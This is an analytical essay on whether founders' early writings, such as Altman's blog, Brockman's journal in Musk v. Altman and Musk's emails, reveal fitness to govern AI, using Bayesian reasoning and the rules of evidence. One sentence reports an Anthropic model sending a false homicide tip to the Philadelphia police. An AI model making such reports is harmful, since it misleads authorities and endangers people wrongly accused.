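# How far early writings of technology founders reveal their temperament and fitness to govern AI

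## The question, the people and the steps of the inference

Technology founders' early writings are the blog posts, student articles, emails and journals they wrote before they held the positions for which others now judge them. Some were public from the start, and others came out years later in lawsuits. Biographers, critics and courts now read them as evidence of what kind of person runs a leading artificial intelligence (AI) company, and sometimes of whether that person should have so much say over AI.

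The question matters because so few people control the companies that build AI. Fortune (2026) reported from SpaceX's share prospectus that in May 2026 Elon Musk had 85% of the votes in the rocket company, which had taken over his AI laboratory xAI. Only one class of shares can vote him out, and he controls that class. He would therefore have to vote against himself to lose the job, as a group of investors pointed out in a letter also covered by Fortune (2026). Mark Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes at Meta on roughly 13% of the shares, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an investors' network. The public did not choose the heads of the other companies either. When Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly,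 no one" (Fortune, 2025).

American law does little to make up for this. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, describe the leading companies as building a system of self-regulation with President Trump's blessing, one that depends on the public trusting them to police themselves. The companies' executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on September 29, 2026. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objected that the commitment gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing sanctions. The government is still involved, since the White House insisted in October that companies report security incidents. But a voluntary promise is only about as reliable as the person who makes it, so people look for evidence about that person.

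The founders also make character an issue themselves. "The leaders of a company, they have to be trustworthy people," Amodei told the newsletter Big Technology in 2025, when explaining why he left OpenAI. He added that technical progress cannot redeem a company whose leader is dishonest or insincere. Amodei was talking about rivals, and others have talked about him in the same way. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie. Altman (2026) wrote in an April blog post that he was proud of refusing Musk the "unilateral control" Musk wanted over OpenAI.

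How much these few people matter is disputed. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) estimated a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company came to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The forecaster says these are largely gut estimates. If they are roughly right, the character of heads of government matters more than that of founders, though both would matter in one of the two most likely routes, where a democratic leader teams up with a leading AI company.

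### The founders and what they wrote

Whether a text counts as early depends on which of the founder's jobs we consider. Altman became chief executive of OpenAI in 2019 and still holds that job, so the first six years of the blog he started in 2013 count as early writing, although he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator for much of that time. In a December 2017 post he argued that people in San Francisco had become less willing than people in Beijing to hear controversial ideas. Two days later he posted a clarification, saying he had made one of his points inelegantly.

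Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021, wrote for the California Institute of Technology's student newspaper in 2003. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its president, kept a private journal that became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk's writings are mostly emails, which he sent to his fellow founders of OpenAI from 2015 on, when he already led Tesla and SpaceX but did not yet have his own AI company. He is now chief executive of SpaceX and said in October 2026 that its AI arm would be renamed SpaceXSI, according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026).

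Zuckerberg, the founder, chair and chief executive of Meta, wrote an online diary as a Harvard student and instant messages during Facebook's first months. Peter Thiel co-founded Palantir, which supplies software to armies and intelligence agencies, and invested early in several AI ventures, though he does not run an AI laboratory. As a student he helped start a conservative newspaper at Stanford, and in 1995 he co-wrote a book attacking multiculturalism on campus. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, in 2010. Before and around that time he wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and a blog with dated forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive.

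Sam Bankman-Fried is the only one of the group whose career has ended in a conviction. He blogged about utilitarian ethics as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud in 2024. He belongs in the group because he was an early investor in Anthropic and because readers can compare what he wrote with what he later did.

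### Temperament, character, judgement and fitness

Readers of these texts often treat evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another. A critic may conclude from an arrogant-sounding sentence that its writer is dishonest, or an admirer may conclude from a good forecast that its writer is safe with power. Four notions therefore need to be considered separately.

Temperament means lasting tendencies of mood and reaction, such as anxiety, boldness or avoidance of conflict. Altman described one such tendency in his April 2026 post, which he wrote within a day of someone throwing a Molotov cocktail at his house. He said he was not proud of being "conflict-averse" and that this had caused great pain for him and OpenAI. He was already chief executive when he wrote the post, so it isn't early writing, but it is about as plain a self-report of temperament as a founder has given.

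Character means lasting moral dispositions such as honesty, fairness and restraint. Whether Bankman-Fried would leave his customers' money alone when he could reach it was a question of character. Judgement is the ability to form accurate beliefs and make sound decisions under uncertainty. Amodei's dealings with Bankman-Fried illustrate it. By Amodei's account in Big Technology, Bankman-Fried was keen on AI and interested in safety, but showed enough warning signs that Amodei kept him off the board and gave him non-voting shares. That was a sound decision on partial information. But Amodei gave this account after FTX collapsed, and hindsight bias (the tendency to see an outcome as foreseeable once one knows it) can make anyone remember warning signs as clearer than they were. He did admit that Bankman-Fried's conduct turned out far worse than he had imagined.

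Fitness to govern AI means having the honesty, competence, independence and acceptance of oversight that decisions about powerful AI require. It depends partly on the person and partly on the person's situation. Business ties, for example, can compromise independence. SpaceX has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). If Amodei had to say in public whether Musk's AI systems were safe, he would be speaking about a supplier his company needs, and Musk would face the same difficulty in speaking about a very large customer. Neither man's early writings provide evidence about this conflict of interest.

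A person can have one of these qualities and lack another. Bankman-Fried directed a reported $500 million of FTX's money into Anthropic for a 13.56% stake, which valued the company at about $3.7 billion. By mid-2025 investors valued it at $61 billion, about sixteen times as much. One lucky or clever bet is weak evidence of good judgement, but it is some evidence, and Bankman-Fried was also convicted of fraud. Temperament also doesn't determine character. Big Technology reports that some of Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI found him abrasive and heavy-handed, but an abrasive man may be scrupulously honest. Altman's avoidance of conflict might make a chief executive more willing to give way to a regulator, or slower to tell a board bad news. Somebody calm, honest and far-sighted would still fall short on oversight if he refused to let anyone check his decisions.

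### What governing AI covers

Governing AI means making decisions about powerful AI systems that bind or endanger people outside the company, and shaping the public rules for those systems. The decisions include when to release a model, which tests it must pass first, who may use it and for what, and what to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Anthropic faced that last decision in 2026 after one of its models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Shaping the rules covers lobbying and public argument. In 2025, for example, Amodei called for controls on the export of advanced chips to China and wrote in the *New York Times* against a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation.

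Much of what founders do is not governing AI. In August 2026, Brockman telephoned OpenAI's chief revenue officer to tell her that her time there was coming to an end, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. He was managing a company, and although the call may reveal something of his temperament, it put nobody outside OpenAI at risk. VandeHei and Allen count the companies' plans for sharing their wealth as part of the new self-government. These include Anthropic's pledge of 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, Altman's idea of a 5% government stake in OpenAI and Musk's promise of a SpaceX share for every American child. Gifts that large bring influence, but they are not decisions about AI systems, and a generous founder could still be careless about releasing a model.

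### From a page to a verdict

To get from an old text to a conclusion about fitness, a reader has to go through six steps:

1. The founder writes the text, for some audience and some purpose.
2. Someone later picks a passage out of it.
3. A reader infers a trait from the passage.
4. The trait lasts from the time of writing until now.
5. The trait shapes what the founder does in office.
6. That conduct meets, or fails, the demands of the office.

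Amodei's student article shows how many things can affect the inference from a text to its author's temperament. He published it on March 3, 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, when he was 19 or 20. He was trying to shame fellow students into action, and writing of that kind rewards heated language. Twenty-two years later, Big Technology quoted a few lines in which he complained that most people opposed the war in principle but would "refuse to give one millisecond of their time". The profile presents the lines as a sign that his parents gave him a sense of responsibility. An unfriendly reader could take them as a sign that he was impatient with anyone less committed than he was. The lines themselves don't settle which reading is right.

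Even if the friendly reading is correct, the inference requires that his sense of responsibility survived two decades, a change of field from physics to biology to AI, and the death of his father, which by his own account redirected his life. It also requires that this sense of responsibility motivates him at Anthropic more than competition or money does. Even then the last step remains open, because people who agree that he acts from conviction disagree about whether his conduct suits the office. He regards his warnings and his calls for export controls as a duty, while Huang sees them as an attempt to keep others out.

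The inference becomes less certain with each step. If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all six hold is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. At 90% a step, it is 53%. The whole inference can't be more likely to hold than its weakest step, so even a superb reading of a passage is of little use if the trait has since faded. A failed step doesn't prove the opposite conclusion, either. If a reader can learn nothing about Amodei today from the 2003 article, the reader has to judge him on whatever other evidence there is.

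Some uses of early writing need fewer steps. A lawyer who cites a journal entry to show what its writer intended that week does not have to establish a lasting trait or the writer's fitness for a role. This is one reason a text that is strong evidence in court can be weak evidence in a biography.

### How far one text should move a reader

The probability that a chain holds does not yet tell a reader how much to change his or her mind. For that one needs the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule for using it is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

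posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, meaning how common the trait is in the relevant group before anyone looks at the individual. An invented example shows the rule at work. Say that 20% of founders resist oversight, that 60% of those write boastful essays when young, and that 40% of the other founders do so too. The prior odds that a given founder resists oversight are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio of a boastful essay is 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5. Multiplying gives posterior odds of 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%. A thousand such founders would divide like this:

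| | Resist oversight | Accept oversight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a boastful essay | 120 | 320 | 440 |
| Did not | 80 | 480 | 560 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 440 who boasted, 120 resist oversight, which is again 27%. The essay therefore raises the probability that a founder resists oversight from 20% to 27%, and a critic who accused every boaster would be wrong about nearly three in four. The lack of an essay lowers the probability to 80 out of 560, or about 14%. Raising it to 50% would take a text with a likelihood ratio of 4. Raising it to 90% would take a ratio of 36, which is possible only for a text that people who accept oversight almost never write.

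Errors in earlier steps of the inference lower the ratio further. If a reader mislabels one in five modest essays as boastful and one in five boastful essays as modest, then 56% of the resisters and 44% of the others are labelled boastful. The ratio drops from 1.5 to about 1.27 and the posterior from 27% to 24%. A second boastful essay by the same founder adds less evidence than the first, because the same habit probably produced both.

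The comparison group matters as much as the text. Boldness may be rare among people in general but common among founders, in which case a bold blog post distinguishes a founder from most people but hardly from other founders. The base rate of fitness to govern AI is even harder to estimate, since the route to leading an AI company does not obviously select for it. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Amodei sees "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading the companies. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an early investor in Anthropic, told Big Technology that at such an early stage an investor has essentially no data and must decide on the people. He saw in Amodei a brilliant scientist who promised to hire other brilliant scientists and keep the company very small. Amodei did hire them, but the company is now very large. Schmidt was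 selecting for scientific talent rather than restraint in office.

The same arithmetic applies to a text that makes its writer look good. To count the 2003 article in Amodei's favour, a reader would need to know how often students who later lead companies responsibly write angry calls to political action, and how often those who later lead them badly do, but nobody appears to have measured either rate.

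## Who wrote the text, and for whom

A founder's audience and purpose affect what he writes. If the occasion would have led him to write much the same sentence whatever sort of person he was, the sentence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is weak evidence about him. The occasion shapes some kinds of text more than others, and in some cases the words are not entirely the founder's own.

### Essays, advice, emails and journals

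A published essay reaches strangers, some of whom will disagree, so its writer tends to answer objections in advance. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, the second half of a blog post from early 2015, Altman predicted that "Internet commentators" would find his proposals too vague and conceded that they would be right. While arguing for government regulation, he also remarked that he generally thinks technology is over-regulated. He may well have believed that, but many of his readers worked in technology, and a writer who wanted to win them over had a reason to say it either way.

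People who write advice for entrepreneurs want readers to act on it, so they favor confident rules over doubts. They may also want something from those readers; Altman was running Y Combinator at the time, and a founder who liked his advice might apply to it for investment. Advice writers also borrow from each other. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's running list of trial exhibits for The Verge, describes a photograph of Jensen Huang apparently delivering a supercomputer to OpenAI. A long quotation about people's capacity for effort hung on the wall behind him. It is sometimes attributed to the American admiral Hyman Rickover, and Altman had echoed it in a 2013 blog post. The post is some evidence that Altman admired the idea, which came from somebody else.

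A private email usually has one reader, and the writer often wants something from that person. On New Year's Day 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that "it's an honor to work alongside you". Eight weeks earlier, he had written in his journal that "the true answer is that we want him out". Musk was then OpenAI's largest donor, which gave Brockman a reason to be gracious. Brockman could also have meant both statements, admiring Musk but still wanting him off the board.

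Musk's emails changed with the reader in the same way. In April 2016 he asked Huang for an early unit of the supercomputer and stressed that OpenAI was a non-profit with no ties to Tesla. That December he told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that the non-profit form "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". OpenAI's non-profit status helped him get what he wanted from Huang but didn't matter to his readers at Neuralink, though he may also have changed his mind in those eight months.

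Only the writer reads a journal while it stays private, so many people trust journals more than the other kinds of text. Brockman's journal is the best available test of whether that trust is justified.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs the speaker nothing to make and doesn't bind him to anything. A costly signal is an act that someone would find too expensive unless he had the quality it is supposed to show. Suppose that being trusted is worth an amount *b* to a founder, and that some act costs *h* to an honest founder and *d* to a dishonest one. The act separates the two if

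*h* < *b* < *d*

because the honest founder gains by doing it and the dishonest one would lose. With cheap talk, *h* and *d* are both zero, so both founders make the statement and nobody can tell them apart by it. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. A founder who tells a colleague what time a meeting starts has no reason to lie.

OpenAI's early fundraising produced both unkept pledges and actual donations. Brockman wrote in an email pitch to donors that he would give $100,000, and the email also mentioned $10 million from Altman. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026), Brockman admitted under oath that he never gave the $100,000 and said he did not believe Altman had given the $10 million. Musk gave about $38 million in all, but this showed only that he was serious about the project.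 Someone who wanted to control the laboratory would have given the money just as readily as someone who wanted to protect humanity, and in October 2015 Musk had told Altman that governance was "critical" because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

A statement can be easy to make at first but require a sacrifice later if the speaker sticks to it. In August 2018 Altman told Musk by email that he was inclined not to take shares in OpenAI's new for-profit arm, because he liked being "completely unconflicted". He added that he might want shares if the company ended up building something valuable other than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general. In October 2022, with OpenAI valued at $20 billion, he told Musk that he still had none. Both messages appear in a later copy of Field's list on the site techyes.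 By then he had given up a great deal of money, which is fairly good evidence that a personal stake in OpenAI was not his main reason for running it. Because he had kept the job of chief executive, his decision not to take shares is not evidence about his appetite for power.

### Altman's 2015 post and his emails to Musk

At the end of the 2015 post, which called on governments to regulate "superhuman machine intelligence", Altman thanked seven people, "especially Dario", for reading drafts of both parts: Dario Amodei, Paul Buchheit, Matt Bush, Patrick Collison, Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser and Geoff Ralston. Amodei had not yet joined OpenAI. Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky, then best known for evaluating charities, now works at Anthropic, whose founders include Amodei and his sister Daniela,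 Karnofsky's wife.

Without the drafts, no outsider can say which ideas came from whom. Altman wrote, for example, that he doubted technical safeguards would prevent anything except accidental errors. That doubt could have come from Amodei or Muehlhauser, so it may not be a sign of Altman's own caution. Altman's warm thanks to Amodei are also not enough reason to credit Amodei with the post's better passages. Readers can still fairly credit Altman with choosing to consult people who had studied the subject and to name them. This counts slightly in favor of his judgement, though thanking well-regarded people is easy and can make a writer look good.

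A few months later, in June 2015, Altman sent a five-part proposal to a single reader, Musk, for a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". A foundation would own the technology. Five people would govern it, and Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that was unclear. Musk replied, "Agree on all." In October Altman proposed that he and Musk become the first members of a safety board, which would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the laboratory released technology that might endanger humanity.

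Altman's public post and his June email to Musk are compatible, though a critic could say that he was telling the public to trust governments while arranging for five rich men to decide. In the email he also mentioned a letter on regulation, which he offered to leave Musk's name off, and in the post he had called for funding groups that follow safety rules. He stressed regulation to the public and governance to Musk, who, unlike the public, could take a seat on the board.

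Karen Hao, a journalist whose book about OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, appeared in 2025, argues that Altman fitted his public language about the dangers of AI to Musk, whose backing he wanted. Altman had a motive. Musk regarded AI as potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat", and by October 2015 Altman was suggesting that Musk begin with a $100 million commitment. The timing is also consistent with Hao's claim, since the post came a few months before that proposal. But Altman may instead have picked up the language from the post's draft readers, who included Muehlhauser and Amodei. Muehlhauser worked on these dangers full time, and anyone who consulted them would probably have come away using similar terms. Proving Hao's claim would need evidence such as an earlier text in which Altman described the risk differently, or a message in which he spoke of adapting his words to Musk. Neither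 the post nor the 2015 exchanges that Field describes contain such evidence, so Hao's argument is plausible but unproven. Even if she is right about the wording, Altman may have believed what he wrote, because people often stress the beliefs they share with someone they hope to recruit.

The emails are clearer evidence of the purpose of OpenAI's founding announcement in December 2015. Musk and Altman drafted its opening together, and the final version stayed close to Musk's draft. Musk told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The following month Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman that sharing all research was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", but that the laboratory could share less as it got closer to building AI. Musk answered, "Yup." The early promises of openness were partly a way to recruit,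 which makes them weaker evidence of the founders' generosity. This applies to Musk as much as to Altman, although Musk later accused OpenAI of abandoning openness.

In an email on October 1, 2022, Altman explained his reasoning to another audience, OpenAI's board. He had been chief executive for three years by then, so the email is not early writing, but it is useful for comparison. Willison reproduced it in *26 posts tagged "sam-altman"* after it came out in Musk's lawsuit. Altman wanted to release a language model that people could run on their own computers, about as capable as OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, before the rival company Stability or anyone else did. He wrote that a release would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

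In a public question-and-answer session on January 31, 2025, Altman discussed the same kind of release in moral terms, saying that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". He may have held both views, or come to the second one later. The board email is stronger evidence of what he was thinking in 2022, since the directors would have to live with the decision and could question him, but he was still trying to persuade them. The directors oversaw a non-profit whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity, and he apparently expected a competitive argument to appeal to them. The email also refers to "extensive discussions" beforehand, so it may leave out reasons the board had already heard.

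### Brockman's journal

Brockman kept personal files of meeting notes and his own thoughts. Musk's lawyers called them a diary and obtained them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Musk had sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in August 2024, alleging that they had taken his donations for a charity and turned it into a business. He also sued Microsoft for helping them.

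The disputed entries date from the autumn of 2017. That summer an OpenAI program had beaten the top human player at the video game Dota 2, and the founders concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations would buy. They began to negotiate over a for-profit company, with Musk taking part. A share table from September gave him 51.20% and gave Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each. Musk also wanted control at the outset. During the negotiations Brockman wrote that it was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Brockman's shares under the proposed split would have been worth $1 billion once the company was worth about $9.1 billion, ignoring later investors.

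The date of this entry affects how bad it looks, and September 2017 is the date to use. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave that date, citing the journal exhibit and Brockman's deposition, in the ruling that FindLaw published online as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She did not give the day, but Brockman was weighing "Elon's terms", which fits the period before Musk broke off the talks on September 20. If so, he was thinking about his share in a company that Musk was also trying to set up. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reported instead that Brockman wrote the entry days after telling Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit, which would suggest he was planning his fortune behind Musk's back. That timing better fits a different line, "it would be nice to be making the billions", which the judge placed days after a meeting with Musk on November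 6.

Musk ended the September talks with an ultimatum. The others could leave or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, and he would pay nothing more until they committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The judge described Brockman's reply as an assurance that he gave through an email to Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and worked for Musk. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that Zilis told Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". If so, some of the words that Musk relied on may have been hers.

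On November 6, after breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. He added, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a switch to a for-profit to bring "a very nasty fight", and expected Musk to say, correctly, that "we weren't honest with him in the end". After meeting Musk, he wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, which he called "pretty morally bankrupt".

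### How each side read it

Musk's side took the entries as a confession. After the January ruling, his lawyer Marc Toberoff told Bloomberg there was substantial evidence that OpenAI's leaders had given "knowingly false assurances" for "personal self-enrichment". On this reading, Brockman knew he wanted a for-profit, let Musk believe otherwise, and privately recognized that this was wrong.

OpenAI answered in a blog post, *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which printed longer extracts. Directly after the line about a lie, Brockman had written that he thought they could tell Musk they had concerns and wanted "to see the fundraising landscape". According to OpenAI, Musk was demanding that Brockman and Sutskever commit to the non-profit on his terms. Brockman was deciding not to make a promise he might break, and he never made it. The same day's notes include a ranked list of options, with a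 for-profit first, a well-funded non-profit second and quitting third. OpenAI did not discuss the $1 billion line.

In the longer extract, the line about commitment looks like the reasoning of someone trying to avoid a lie. The extract helps Brockman less with his prediction that Musk would rightly complain of dishonesty. He was imagining what would happen if they later changed course without Musk, but he evidently thought that what they were telling Musk at the time would then look misleading. Whether it was misleading depends on what Musk heard. Brockman recorded in his notes that he told Musk they wanted to get more results and raise funds within the non-profit, and until January 2018 he was still telling him that OpenAI would try its best to remain a non-profit. A listener could take these as promises or as statements of a current plan.

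Gonzalez Rogers quoted the entries at length on January 15, 2026, when she refused to dismiss the main claims against OpenAI before trial. At that stage, a judge has to view the evidence in the light most favorable to the party resisting dismissal, in this case Musk, and draw every justified inference in his favor. She decided that the claims should go to trial and did not find that Brockman had lied, though news reports treated the ruling as a blow to him.

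### The testimony and the verdict

Brockman testified over two days in May. TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that he described the journal as "deeply personal writings that were never meant for the world to see" and said it contained nothing he was ashamed of. He explained that in the $1 billion passage he was trying to work out whether he would be satisfied with his working life. The line about stealing the non-profit concerned a plan to remove Musk from the board. Elizabeth Lopatto reported in The Verge that, by Brockman's account, he and Sutskever dropped the plan because it felt wrong personally, though right for the mission. Musk left the board voluntarily in February 2018.

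The journal gives some support to Brockman's explanation of the "steal" line, since he noted there that Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out". But Brockman gave the explanation as a defendant, more than eight years later, and the line mentions converting the non-profit, not just removing a director. OpenAI did create a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Altman had sent Musk a term sheet in August 2018 and received no answer. But the judge found no evidence that Altman told Musk that OpenAI had moved substantially all of its assets into the new company. It is to Brockman's credit that he saw the moral problem in 2017, but he may not have respected it in 2019.

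Brockman conceded more about money. In his deposition he said that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motive and that it "definitely mattered" to him. At trial he valued his stake at almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked why he hadn't given $29 billion of it to the OpenAI non-profit, since he had said he wanted $1 billion. Brockman replied that the non-profit now held shares worth more than $150 billion. His concession makes it hard to dismiss the 2017 line as a stray thought. The line does little to distinguish him from other start-up founders, since wanting to become very rich is presumably common among them, but it is more informative because he was working at a non-profit.

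On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury, whose verdict the judge was free to reject, found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the case, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. The jurors had to consider what Musk knew, or should have known, and when. They did not have to decide whether Brockman or Altman had deceived him, and they made no finding against Brockman. The verdict is therefore not proof that Brockman was honest, or that he deceived Musk and escaped on a technicality.

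### Is private writing more sincere?

In *The OpenAI trial and the end of 'informal' communications*, Rubinowitz (2026) states the common belief that people draft formal documents with regulators and shareholders in mind, while private messages "capture intent in real time". He says jurors tend to find the private messages more reliable as evidence of motive. Rubinowitz is a litigator, and he offers no data on whether the jurors are right.

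Brockman probably had the thoughts he recorded in his journal in 2017. He had nothing to gain then by lying in it, and several of the entries make him look bad, so he is unlikely to have written them for show.

A private note can be sincere and still record only a passing thought. In his notes for a single day, Brockman wrote that he wanted a for-profit, preferred the non-profit to a merger with Tesla, was considering quitting, wanted Musk gone, and thought it would be wrong to take the non-profit from him. He could not have been firmly resolved on all of these. People often write to make up their minds, and in doing so they write down options they later reject. A public statement may be less candid, but it has at least one advantage as evidence, in that the speaker has usually decided to stand by it.

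Journals also contain other people's words. Brockman's notes for November 6 include the sentence "I'm very good at getting people to part with their money", which Musk had said to him. A hurried reader might take it for Brockman's own boast because it fits the $1 billion line. Someone writing a private journal may also want to impress himself. After the meeting, Brockman wrote that if they succeeded at fundraising, they would have shown Musk that they could beat him at something he was great at.

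A reader trying to tell a lasting motive from a passing thought can check whether it recurs and whether the writer acted on it. Brockman's interest in wealth appears in September and again in November, and he confirmed it under oath years later. His wish to push Musk out appears in November, but he and Sutskever decided against it. The passages about wealth are therefore better evidence of a lasting motive than the one about Musk.

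The same check works on Musk. In February 2018, around the time he left OpenAI's board and agreed to keep donating and advising, he texted Zilis to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI while he tried to move three or four of its people to Tesla. The plan was serious, since he had hired the researcher Andrej Karpathy away from OpenAI the previous June and had written then that its founders would "want to kill me".

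### What American courts do with such texts

Rule 404 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars lawyers from using someone's character to prove that he acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. Musk's lawyers could not argue that Brockman was greedy and had therefore betrayed a charity, but they could use the $1 billion line to show his motive in 2017, because the rule allows evidence of motive, intent and plans. Biographers usually make the inference that the rule forbids, from an old text to a trait and from the trait to later conduct.

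The rules do let lawyers attack a witness's truthfulness, since jurors have to decide whether to believe the testimony. Altman's honesty came up repeatedly at the trial. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that the former director Helen Toner spoke of a "pattern of behavior" in his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman disagreed with this testimony. Because the testimony came from people who had worked with him while he was chief executive, it bears more directly on his conduct in office than anything he wrote in 2015.

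Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 801 makes an exception for a party's own words when the other side uses them against him. Brockman was a defendant, so Musk's lawyers could put his journal before the jury. Admitting a journal this way does not mean the court considers it sincere. The rule's drafters required no guarantee that such statements are trustworthy and relied instead on the adversary system, in which a party can take the stand and explain himself.

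In March 2026, Gonzalez Rogers decided a related dispute on the basis of authorship. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, excluded testimony that quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's removal in 2023, because no witness had written the article. It allowed questions about an *Economist* article by Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley, because they could testify about their own words. Rule 403 also lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Gonzalez Rogers warned both sides that too many questions about Musk's politics or his relationship with Zilis could fail that test.

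Under Rule 106, on completeness, if one side introduces part of a statement, the other may require the introduction of any other part that the jury should in fairness consider at the same time. Since 2023 this has applied even if the added part would otherwise be hearsay. The rule matters for a journal because a defendant usually can't introduce his own private writing to make himself look good. Nobody enforces such a rule on biographers or journalists, and their subjects can't insist on replying in the same pages.

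Brockman called the publicity around his journal "very painful", and some people will object to judging him by writing he never meant others to read. That is a reasonable complaint about privacy, but it doesn't make the entries false. Discovery exists because people accused of wrongdoing rarely volunteer the documents that would show it, and an exemption for journals would be easy to abuse. The stronger objection is that private writing is hard to interpret. Brockman was writing for himself, so he had no need to explain what "steal" refers to, mark which sentences were somebody else's, or correct a thought he had dropped. Later readers have to work this out themselves, and they usually already have a view of him.

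The trial may also make future journals less useful. Rubinowitz warns executives that courts can now obtain their informal messages and, in most circumstances, their conversations with chatbots. A founder who heeds that warning will either stop keeping a journal or write one with a jury in mind, and expressions of conscience written for a jury are weak evidence of what the founder really felt.

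## How passages are chosen and quoted

Musk's lawyers picked the most damaging lines from Brockman's journal, and OpenAI could respond by publishing the lines around them. Outside court, people rarely supply the context for quotations from founders' early writing. Most readers see a few sentences that someone else selected from a large body of work, usually after the author became famous or disgraced. The person selecting them already knew how the author's career had gone and was often looking for passages that fit it.

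A dated collection of Altman's essays on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, runs to about 193,000 characters. His much-quoted post about founders and religion has about 520, equal to less than 0.3% of the collection. Quotations from the rest could support almost any portrait of him. In December 2023, a month after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated him, he advised readers "don't let good process excuse bad results", which a critic could quote as contempt for procedure. An admirer looking for a sign of his values could quote a 2020 passage in which he praised the founders of Y Combinator for building a community around it, which he said "requires not being greedy". He wrote both as chief executive of OpenAI, so neither is early writing, but a critic or an admirer could search his older posts in the same way.

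### Altman's post about religion

Altman opened *Successful people* with a quoted saying that successful people create companies, more successful people create countries, and the most successful people create religions. He had heard it from Qi Lu, then a senior executive at Microsoft, and wasn't sure of its source. He added that the most successful founders want to create "something closer to a religion" and end up starting a company because that proves to be the easiest way to do it. He ended by writing that he thought this was most of the reason big companies generally don't come from pivots, the start-up term for dropping one business idea and trying another.

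The saying's author is therefore unknown, and only the remark about founders is Altman's. He was making a point about business, that founders who begin with a purpose do better than those who go looking for a product.

Karen Hao used the post as one of two epigraphs to *Empire of AI*. The other is from Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later criticized AI. A teacher who assigns the book quoted part of the Altman epigraph in a comment under Parry's *they want (you) to believe*, and a reader submitted an extract to Goodreads' *Empire of AI Quotes* in which Hao dates the remark to 2013. Both match Altman's wording exactly. *Asking important questions about AI*, a Position Papers review by a critic of the book's politics, also reports that the book begins with the phrase about "something closer to a religion".

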